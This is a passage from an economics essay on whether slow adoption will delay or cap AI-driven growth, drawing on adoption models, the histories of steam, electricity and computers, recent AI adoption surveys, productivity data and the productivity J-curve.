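So far we have assumed that the frontier grows at a steady rate in the long run, but many arguments for explosive growth predict that its growth will accelerate, with each advance making the next one come sooner. Under the Nelson–Phelps equation, slow adoption cannot prevent the economy from accelerating too, because the economy closes a fixed share of its gap with the frontier each year, and that gap widens as the frontier advances. If the frontier's growth settled at 100% a year instead of 30%, an economy with φ at 0.05 would also grow at 100%. The technology in use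 would fall to 5% of the frontier, but the lag would shrink from 6.5 years to three.

Under the logistic equation, the economy would continue to grow at no more than 5%.

Acceleration can also come from feedback. Suppose that the frontier advances according to

T' = δA^m

where m says how strongly progress responds to the technology in use. The earlier feedback equation is the case where m is exactly one. As in Trammell and Korinek's model of automated research, growth accelerates only if the extra resources for research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

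If m is below one, the difficulty makes growth fade unless something else, such as a rising population, sustains it. In this case, slow adoption makes the economy poorer at any given date but does not affect the growth rate it eventually reaches.

If m is above one, growth accelerates without limit, and slow adoption that allows skipping only postpones the acceleration. For example, suppose m is 1.5, δ is 0.3, and there is initially no gap between the frontier and the technology in use. With immediate adoption, growth begins at 30%, and output becomes infinite in just under seven years. With φ at 0.05, growth passes 30% after about 32 years, and output becomes infinite after about 45. No real economy would reach infinite output, because natural resources or something else would run short first. But the same friction held growth at 10% permanently when m was one, and here it causes a delay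 of a few decades.

A permanent reduction in growth through feedback therefore requires progress to respond to use almost exactly in proportion, or to keep doing so throughout the period of interest. This special case can still be a good guide to the next half-century. With m at 1.05, output would take 67 years to become infinite even if adoption were immediate. The logistic limit, however, holds growth to φ whatever the value of m.

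These results all treat φ as constant, but it may not be. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Tom Davidson in which partial automation of mental work speeds up later adoption. If φ keeps rising as AI improves, any limit on growth that depends on φ rises too. A large rise in φ would turn the cap in the logistic example into a delay.

### Conditions for delay and for a cap

Slow adoption delays growth without lowering its long-run rate if firms can skip to the latest technology and either of these holds:

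- The frontier advances at the same rate whether or not the slow adopters use it.
- The frontier depends on use, but progress responds more than proportionally (m above one), so growth eventually accelerates anyway.

Slow adoption caps the growth rate if φ stays bounded and either of these holds:

- Firms cannot improve by more than a fixed percentage a year, new firms cannot get around the limit, and the frontier grows faster than that percentage.
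- The frontier advances in proportion to use (m equal to one). Any progress that needs no users puts a floor under the growth rate.

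## What happened with steam, electricity and computers?

The equations in the previous section depend on how quickly economies adopt new technology, and most of the evidence on this comes from history. Steam power, electricity and computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Some economists conclude from this that AI will bring an economic boom, but only after a delay. The same history could also be evidence that AI will bring no boom at all.

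### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimated how much steam power then added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. Crafts multiplied the growth in steam power per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned for their owners, then added the savings from steam power getting cheaper.

Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. But income from steam engines made up only 1.2% of national income, so the extra power added 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. Cheaper power added another 0.06 percentage points. Crafts made similar calculations for railways, which also ran on steam.

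| Period | Added by stationary engines (percentage points a year) | Added by railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. An earlier version of Crafts's paper put the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), dates the peak of steam's contribution to growth to about a hundred years after Watt's engine.

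Much of that delay happened because early steam engines were expensive to run. For the same work, engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century burned 5, and those of the early 20th century burned 2. In a Lancashire textile mill, a year's steam power cost about £20 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870. Until 1830 British industry got more power from water than from steam, because water was often cheaper. Keeping a waterwheel in 1820 was a sensible choice, so only part of the 80 years counts as adoption friction.

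Railways spread faster. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's national output. Their largest contribution to growth came within 40 years. Railway companies built a new system and did not have to refit old mills, which fits the earlier point that new organisations can avoid the limits on old ones.

Steam's total effect was also small. The contributions in the table add up to a gain of about 23% in output per worker over 150 years. If Britain had received that whole gain in one decade, annual growth would have been only about two percentage points higher during that decade. So even much faster adoption of steam would not have caused explosive growth. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as factories clustering once better engines made large sites practical, and Crafts thinks these may have been much more important after 1850.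 But explosive growth for a decade requires output to rise more than tenfold, and nobody suggests that the missing benefits were nearly that large.

### Electricity

In a 19th-century factory, one steam engine or waterwheel usually drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. According to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

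American factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. At first, owners replaced the engine but kept the shafts that drove the machines. In 1895, a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found electric motors in the basement next to the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, factories divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Finally, they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement known as unit drive.

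Electric motors made up 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Homes adopted electricity no faster at first. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, cites the economic historian Paul David's figure that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting around 1900, about twenty years after the light bulb was invented.

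Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved some energy, but David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the larger gains came from redesigning the factory. With unit drive, where each machine had its own motor, a company could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. It could use single-storey buildings with lighter walls, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. It could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

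The effect on productivity came late and was large. TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, and output per unit of capital rose most where electrification had gone furthest.

David and Wright blame the delay mainly on old factories that still worked, because replacing a usable building to get a better layout was not worth the money. Electricity was also expensive for a long time. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that its real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. High investment in the 1920s then gave companies the chance to build new plants around unit drive. Devine (1983) reports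 in *From Shafts to Wires* that some older plants still ran their shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

This kind of friction resembles the Nelson–Phelps equation, in which a fixed share of firms move straight to the best technology each year. A company building a factory in 1925 could skip the intermediate layouts. If AI mainly faces this kind of friction, slow adoption will delay growth but not cap it.

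The surge had other causes besides electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Henry Ford's moving assembly line was spreading at the same time. David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s to the combination of these changes with electrification.

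Even this surge was modest across the whole economy. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing and 14% in farming, but by 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 2% a year.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. David reports that American TFP, adjusted for the quality of labour and capital, grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966. From 1966 to 1989 it grew by 0.04% a year, although businesses were buying computers in large numbers.

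One explanation was that the statistics missed many of the benefits. An airline that takes bookings by telephone 24 hours a day provides a better service, but official output figures may not record the improvement. Another was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. Daniel Sichel estimated that hardware and software together added about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993.

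David preferred a third explanation, which he first set out in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He argued that businesses were at the stage factories had reached around 1900, using the new machines within the old organisation. Many companies kept their mainframes and used personal computers only as terminals for them, much as mill owners had attached electric motors to old shafts. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, partly because staff had to learn to use it. Later economists added that measured productivity can fall while firms pay for such changes, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

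Productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. Crafts presents Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's estimates for American businesses outside farming, which separate the contribution of information and communications technology (ICT) from that of everything else.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, % a year | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Contribution of ICT, percentage points | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
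| Everything else, percentage points | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

ICT accounts for the whole acceleration. Even before 1990, it added more to growth each year than steam ever had. Crafts therefore concluded that ICT had affected growth quite quickly by historical standards, and suggested that the real paradox was that people had expected so much.

The estimates only partly support David's comparison with the redesigned factory. Of the 1.79 points, 0.77 came from rising productivity in the industries that made ICT equipment and 1.02 from businesses having more of that equipment. If companies were also gaining from better organisation, this should appear mainly as TFP growth outside the ICT industries. This growth contributed 0.32 points in 1974–90, 0.61 in 1991–95 and 0.47 in 1996–2001, so its contribution fell as the boom began but remained higher than in 1974–90.

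Productivity grew faster until about 2004, then its growth fell back to roughly the earlier rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that productivity growth has been modest in the era of smartphones, cloud computing and mature machine learning. If the extra 0.9 percentage points of annual growth after 1995 lasted for nine years, they left output per hour about 8% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a fairly small level effect.

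### Late arrival and shallow use

Britain and the United States led in these technologies. Data on other countries let us separate two ways of lagging behind: getting a technology late, and using it little once it has arrived.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) builds on this work with 25 technologies in 139 countries and also measures how intensively each country used them.

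Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) reports that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology. The average lag was 130 years for the mechanical spindles of the 1770s and 110 years for the ships of the 1780s. But the gap in how much countries use each technology has widened. On average, countries outside the West use a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones, and the shortfall is larger for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago.

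The method relies on the shape of each country's adoption curve. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give a simple version, which in slightly different notation is

log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag before the technology arrives. The constant a reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. A longer lag moves the curve right, and lower intensity moves it down.

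Suppose that c is one and that two otherwise identical countries have lags of zero and 40 years. Fifty years after the invention, the late country uses the technology a fifth as much as the early one. After 200 years, it uses it four-fifths as much, so the effect of a late start fades. But a country that adopts when the leader does and uses the technology half as intensively is still at half the leader's level after 200 years.

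Low intensity of use therefore looks more like a cap than a delay for these countries, because waiting does not remove it. It caps their income relative to the leaders', not their long-run growth rate. They grow more slowly only while the gap in use is widening, as it has been for two centuries.

In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times as high. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in technology adoption account for about three-quarters of the increase. How late technologies arrived mattered most in the 19th century, and how much countries used them mattered most in the 20th.

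It is less clear whether this cap is permanent. Comin and Mestieri list possible causes, including taxes, interest groups that block a technology, missing roads and lack of credit, but they do not try to establish which of them matter. A government could change most of these. Fink and colleagues added recent digital and renewable-energy technologies to the data. They see signs that use is converging for technologies introduced since 2000, and find that the average lag has fallen from 50 years for technologies introduced before 1950 to 15 years for those introduced since 2000. Part of that fall may appear only because nobody can yet observe a 40-year lag for something invented in 2005.

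*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier study by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, a rate that would halve a gap in 17 years. This is consistent with the widening gap between rich and poor countries, because late starters can catch up part of the way with each technology while the gap that remains is larger for each new one.

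They also found that technologies do not follow an S-curve when the measure includes how much people use them. The number of households with electricity levels off once every household has it, but people keep finding more uses for electricity. A technology can therefore keep adding to growth after everyone has adopted it, which the earlier S-curve examples leave out.

### Delayed surges or overlapping waves?

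The history of steam, electricity and computers can be read as a series of delayed surges in productivity, which would support the expectation that AI will raise growth. The gains arrived about 80 years after Watt's engine, 40 years after the first commercial power stations and 25 years after the first microprocessor in 1971. The wait was shorter and the effect larger for ICT than for steam. If that trend continues, AI's surge could come soon and be bigger than the last one.

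Whether the delay has shrunk from one technology to the next, though, depends on the starting dates chosen. Measured from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, the delay for computers is about 50 years, longer than for electricity. Watt's engine also improved on steam engines that had been pumping water out of mines for decades.

The other reading is based on America's 150 years of steady 2% growth. Total factor productivity grew at almost the same rate from 1890 to 1929 as from 1929 to 1966. On this view, several technologies are always spreading at once, each too slowly to produce a boom, and AI will be the next one. It may keep growth at 2% as the effects of older inventions fade.

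The two readings differ partly because they average growth over periods of different lengths. TFP growth in American factories was below 1% a year for three decades and above 5% for the next, or roughly 2% a year over the 40 years. The decades after 1966 are harder to reconcile with smooth growth, because TFP barely grew for more than 20 years.

Crafts's results for Britain cast doubt on the idea that one technology at a time drives growth, because steam was never important enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy. Some economists had blamed a late-Victorian slowdown on the steam boom ending before electricity could replace it as a source of growth. Crafts found that steam's contribution to TFP growth fell by only about 0.1 percentage points, far too little to have caused the slowdown.

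Suppose the overlapping waves are real, and that a new technology arrives every 20 years and eventually raises output by half. If each takes 10 years to spread, growth alternates between about 4% a year for a decade and nothing for a decade. If each takes 60 years, three are always spreading at once and growth is a steady 2% a year. Slower diffusion smooths growth in this example but doesn't change the average, which depends only on how much each technology adds and how often a new one arrives.

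Steady growth is therefore some evidence that slow diffusion smooths out the effect of any single technology, but not that diffusion holds the long-run rate at 2%. If AI led to inventions of the same size every two years instead of every 20, and each still took 60 years to spread, growth would climb over 60 years to more than 20% a year. This assumes that firms can absorb 30 such technologies at once, which would be impossible under the logistic equation in the previous section. The assumption has never been tested, because inventions have never arrived so quickly.

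So the argument from 2% growth is strong against the claim that AI will cause explosive growth just by being as important as electricity, but much weaker against the claim that AI will speed up invention itself.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Steam, electricity and computers are a very small sample, and economists disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of 16, from the domestication of plants to the internet. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough to contain so many separate revolutions.

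With so few cases, coincidences are easy to find. David calculated that the share of factory power supplied by the smaller motors inside factories grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914. Computers' share of the services provided by all business equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. David used the match to answer critics who thought computers were spreading too fast for the comparison with electricity to be useful, but he warned against treating such resemblances as a forecast.

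Steam, electricity and computers all offered far smaller gains than the tenfold or hundredfold ones in the earlier examples. Their history shows that adoption can take decades when the reward is a few per cent more output a year. A company that could multiply its output would have a far stronger reason to scrap its old factory.

In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) argues that the old delays will nevertheless recur with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Bryan imagines a farmer in 1885 trying to predict how electricity and the petrol engine would change agriculture. The farmer might foresee electric light in the kitchen and a quicker drive to market. Tractors and electric water pumps mattered far more, but thirty years later the farmer would still have lacked many of their benefits. Tractors needed new ploughs, adjustable wheels for different crops,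 larger farms, grain silos and mechanics. Similarly, Bryan expects an agent that negotiates a company's purchases to need legally recognised contracts and information that employees may prefer to hide.

People had to devise and build those additions to the tractor and work out the new factory layouts. Steam engines and electric motors could not help plan their own use, and the computers of the 1980s could help only a little. AI agents may be able to take over some of that work, so the historical delays could be a poor guide to the delays with AI. But planning was only part of what delayed electrification. In 1900, even a factory owner with a perfect design would have had to wait until power was cheaper and the old buildings were worth replacing.

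## How fast is AI being adopted, and what has it done to productivity?

About a quarter of American businesses use AI. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

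The Bureau has changed the question twice, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, which gave much lower figures. In October 2026 it began calling AI "Super Intelligence" in the survey because of an executive order. The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

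If the rise between the two changes followed a logistic curve, AI would take about nine years to spread from 10% of firms to 90%. By the same calculation, electric motors took about 31 years to go from 10% to 90% of the power in American factories. But the motor figures measure share of power, while the AI figures count any firm that used AI at all.

AI adoption has slightly exceeded firms' own expectations. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Six months after the last of those surveys, 25% were using it.

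### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates of AI use range from 5% to almost 90%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys for the Federal Reserve. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) covers figures from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. TechInformed reports figures for workers from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

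| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Late October 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| The same, but weighted by number of employees | Winter 2025–26 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |
| Workers whose firms use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
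| People in McKinsey's survey whose organisations use AI regularly | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |
| Workers who use AI on the job | Early 2026 | 43% | TechInformed |
| Workers who use generative AI on the job every day | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Work hours spent using AI | Early 2026 | 5.2% | TechInformed |

Firm size explains part of the difference. Allen notes that firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. Willison reports that by October 2026 about 41% of these large firms used AI, compared with 21% of firms with five to nine employees. A count of firms therefore mostly measures adoption by small businesses.

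Firm size explains only part of the difference. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%, still far below the 78% that executives reported at about the same time. Allen suggests that businesses answering the Census survey may think it asks only about substantial use. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

Some employers probably don't know how much their staff use AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that reported workers using AI in their tasks employed 41% of the workforce. In a separate survey at about the same time, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work. Both figures could be exactly right only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did.

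McKinsey's and Ramp's figures describe unusual groups. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and Ramp's customers are businesses that chose a particular spending platform. Ramp's data also tracks payments for AI, which do not show that anyone used it.

### Wide but shallow

AI has reached most kinds of work, but it takes up a small part of the working week. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked American workers which tasks they used generative AI for. At least a fifth of workers used it in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, but in most of those cases fewer than half did.

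In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. In the Census Bureau's data, two-thirds of firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over.

It is unclear how fast the share of work hours spent using AI is rising. The Nightly reports that it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, but another report puts it at 5.2% in early 2026. The two reports may have calculated the share differently. Poleg, who tracks the survey of workers through mid-2026, describes the share as rising slowly.

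Hours are also becoming a worse measure of how much AI does. An agent that works alone overnight adds nothing to the hours people spend using AI, even if it finishes a week's work. Computer records can capture some of this work. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations. It measures use in output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates.

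Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, far faster than the number of firms using AI. Among firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers using more.

Four times as many tokens need not mean four times as much useful work, because a newer model may write longer answers to the same question. In June 2025, some of the firms had also just bought the product and were still giving staff access.

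### Comparison with personal computers and the internet

AI reached in two years the level of adoption that the internet took about five years to reach, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). The report draws on work by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who are the usual source for comparisons with earlier technologies and also run the survey behind many of the American worker figures. The first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981, and most American homes didn't have one until 20 years later.

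AI's lead is smaller at work. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* reports that, in the 2024 version of the comparison, generative AI spread through workplaces about as fast as computers did after the IBM PC came out. The productivity boom from computers came only in the mid-1990s, so adoption at that speed does not guarantee quick gains.

AI was also easier to start using than the personal computer. In 1981 a new computer user had to buy a machine and learn to operate it. Appel and colleagues point out that AI runs on equipment people already have and can be used by typing or speaking. These advantages make AI much cheaper to try than a computer was, but they do little to reduce the cost of redesigning a business around it.

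Adoption has kept growing since that comparison. Quality Digest reports that the share of American adults under 65 who used generative AI rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 54.6% a year later. Use at work grew more slowly, from 33.3% to 37.4%, but reached about 41% by November 2025.

### The effect on productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has been growing at about its long-run average rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these figures for American businesses outside farming:

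| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

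Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, an acceleration nearly as large as that of the 1990s computer boom. But ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, about three years into the period. In an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect AI eventually to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

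Output per hour can rise without better technology, for example when a firm buys more equipment for each worker or runs its existing machines harder. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

Some of that investment is in AI itself, but building data centres is different from benefiting from the AI they run. Carollo and colleagues find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, partly because companies expect more demand for AI services than they have now.

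The evidence that AI has raised productivity is stronger in individual industries. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) finds that productivity in the information sector has grown unusually fast since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software companies, which are among the heaviest users of AI, but some of them also make and sell it.

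Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, compared industries across the economy and found that those that had adopted more AI tended to have faster productivity growth. But a small set of industries accounted for most of the pickup in national productivity growth, and differences in AI adoption explained little of that pickup.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In another survey of American executives, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, respondents reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller.

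We should expect small effects from such light use. Suppose AI makes people 25% more productive during the 5.7% of work hours in which they use it. Output per hour would then be 1.4% higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add less than half a percentage point a year to growth, which would be hard to detect in national statistics. Revisions alone raised the latest yearly growth figure from 2.1% to 2.4%.

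The productivity figures are weak evidence of how useful AI is when people use it. Even if AI doubled what people got done in the hours they spend using it, output would rise by only 5.7%. A tenfold gain in output would require AI to do far more of the work, much of it without taking up anyone's time.

### What the data can decide

We would see light use and small productivity gains early on whether slow adoption was going to delay an AI boom, flatten it or cap it. We would also see them if AI had only recently become good enough to do much of the work.

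To see how little the early figures reveal, imagine two economies in which people use AI for 5% of work, and that share is initially growing at 30% a year. In one, AI can eventually spread to all work. In the other, something stops it at 20%. If both follow logistic curves, their paths look like this:

| Years from now | Share of work, no ceiling | Share of work, ceiling at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
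| 2 | 9% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 14% |
| 10 | 55% | 19% |

After two years the difference is half a percentage point, the same size as the unexplained gap between the 5.7% and 5.2% estimates of work hours. The ceiling becomes obvious only as the second economy approaches it.

The speed of the rollout is nearly as uncertain. If the share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7% in about nine months, adoption following a logistic curve would take about 9 years to go from 10% to 90%. If the share had reached only 5.2% by early 2026, the same rise would take about 20 years. In the earlier examples, a tenfold gain could produce explosive growth only if the rollout took no more than about 12 years. Only the 9-year estimate is within that limit, and neither estimate measures the share of tasks that AI performs by itself.

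There is better evidence that AI's lack of ability only partly explains low use. Bick and colleagues found that measures of how well AI suits a person's work explain only about half of the variation in use between workers. Some people use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues also found large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe. Adoption was closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use.

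These differences suggest that adoption friction is already limiting the use of existing AI, but they don't show whether the friction will last. Much of the data also covers models from 2025, which could not reliably finish the day-long jobs that the best systems now often finish. For many tasks, firms may have had a usable product for less than a year.

The most useful measure would be how heavily early adopters use AI over time. If their use levelled off while people still did most of the work, that would suggest a ceiling that latecomers would probably reach too. If it kept rising, low use elsewhere would look more like a delay. The fourfold growth that Chatterji and colleagues found is evidence that these firms had not reached a ceiling by mid-2025, but nine months is too short to show where one might be. The early adopters among listed American companies are also larger than other firms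 and spend more on research, so they may be able to use AI more heavily than latecomers can.

Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times would also help show whether slow adoption delays growth or caps it. If firms that start in 2027 use AI as heavily after six months as the 2024 adopters did after three years, later adopters can skip steps, and slow adoption is more likely to mean a delay. If each group takes just as long as the last, there may be a limit on how fast an organisation can change. Economists could also track how long typical firms take to use what the best AI can do. It would suggest a delay if that lag stabilises, and a cap on growth if it keeps getting longer.

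New models can help test whether AI's ability limits its adoption. If the same firms suddenly use AI much more after a better model comes out, the old model was probably limiting their use. Appel and colleagues saw something like this after Anthropic added web search to its chatbot, Claude, in March 2025. Searching databases and other electronic sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% of use.

More often, the cause of a change in AI use is hard to identify. Over eight months in 2025, the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. Appel and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from better models and how much from people learning to delegate. Researchers could investigate this by giving some firms a new model several months before others and comparing how their use changes.

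## Is reorganising firms a one-off cost or a recurring one?

A factory owner who rebuilt around electric motors in the 1920s could keep the new layout for decades, but a company that reorganises around AI this year may have to start again when a much better model comes out. A one-off cost delays the gains from AI. A recurring cost could leave the economy permanently poorer than it would otherwise be and, under some conditions, also cap growth.

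A company that reorganises mostly builds intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as redesigned processes, trained staff, software and organised data. Economists call part of this work co-invention, because users of a new technology have to invent ways to apply it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, describe how co-invention affected the spread of the internet among nearly 87,000 American workplaces in 2000. Email and web browsing needed little co-invention, and workplaces outside the big cities were slightly more likely to use them. Systems for managing customers or planning a whole company's resources needed a lot of it and spread faster in big cities, where expertise was easier to find.

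### How the J-curve works

Statisticians count a new machine as part of a country's output, but they miss much of the intangible capital that firms build for themselves. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this distorts measured productivity. While a firm is building intangible capital, it produces less of what statisticians count, so its productivity appears to fall. Later, that capital helps to produce ordinary goods and services, but because it was never counted as an input, the firm appears to get more out of the same staff and equipment. On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like a J.

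In their example, a firm wants its customers to order online. It has to write software and teach customers to use it, which takes people away from producing goods. Suppose the firm normally produces 100 units a year and diverts a tenth of its effort to the project for two years. After that, the project earns a lasting return of 10% a year on its cost.

| | Before | During the two years | Afterwards |
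|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 90 | 102 |
| Investment they do not count | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Apparent change in productivity since the start | – | −10% | +2% |

The firm's true productivity never changes in this example. The firm gives up 20 units of output and gets a normal return of two units a year. If the new system also raised its true productivity, output would end up above 102.

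For a whole economy, the error in TFP growth is

true growth − measured growth = h · v · (g_I − g_K)

Here v is measured investment in the new technology as a share of output, and h is the value of the hidden investment that goes with each measured dollar, including the cost of disruption. g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment in the technology and of the capital stock. Suppose measured investment is 1% of output, each dollar of it comes with nine hidden dollars, and investment is growing ten percentage points faster than capital. Official figures then understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. When investment slows and capital grows faster than investment, they overstate it.

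The error in measured productivity disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate, even if firms keep building intangible capital forever. Research and development is close to this state. Each dollar spent on it creates two or three dollars of stock-market value, but it hardly distorts the productivity figures because companies have invested in it steadily for decades.

The distortion is larger for computers and software, which are newer. To estimate h, Brynjolfsson and colleagues drew on earlier research in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of stock-market value, but they used $10. In the 2018 draft, correcting for software raised estimated American TFP by 18.2% at the start of 2017, and correcting for hardware raised it by 4.4%. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), gives a lower total of 15.9% for both at the end of 2017.

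The correction to TFP is modest when spread over the years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that it was already 11.3% at the end of 2004, so between then and 2017 it added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Their method also relies on investors valuing companies correctly, so during a stock-market bubble it would count high share prices as intangible capital. For AI, they found effects that were "small but growing".

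The J-curve describes a delay because Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that intangible investment is worth what it costs. But a firm whose AI project fails goes through the same dip in productivity, so a dip doesn't show that a boom will follow. Agrawal and colleagues cite research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Six years later, those in places with few health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit.

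### Evidence from firms that adopted AI

The most detailed evidence of a dip comes from American factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to ask plant managers how they used AI in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Typical uses were inspecting products with machine vision, predicting when equipment would fail and forecasting sales. Their companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI.

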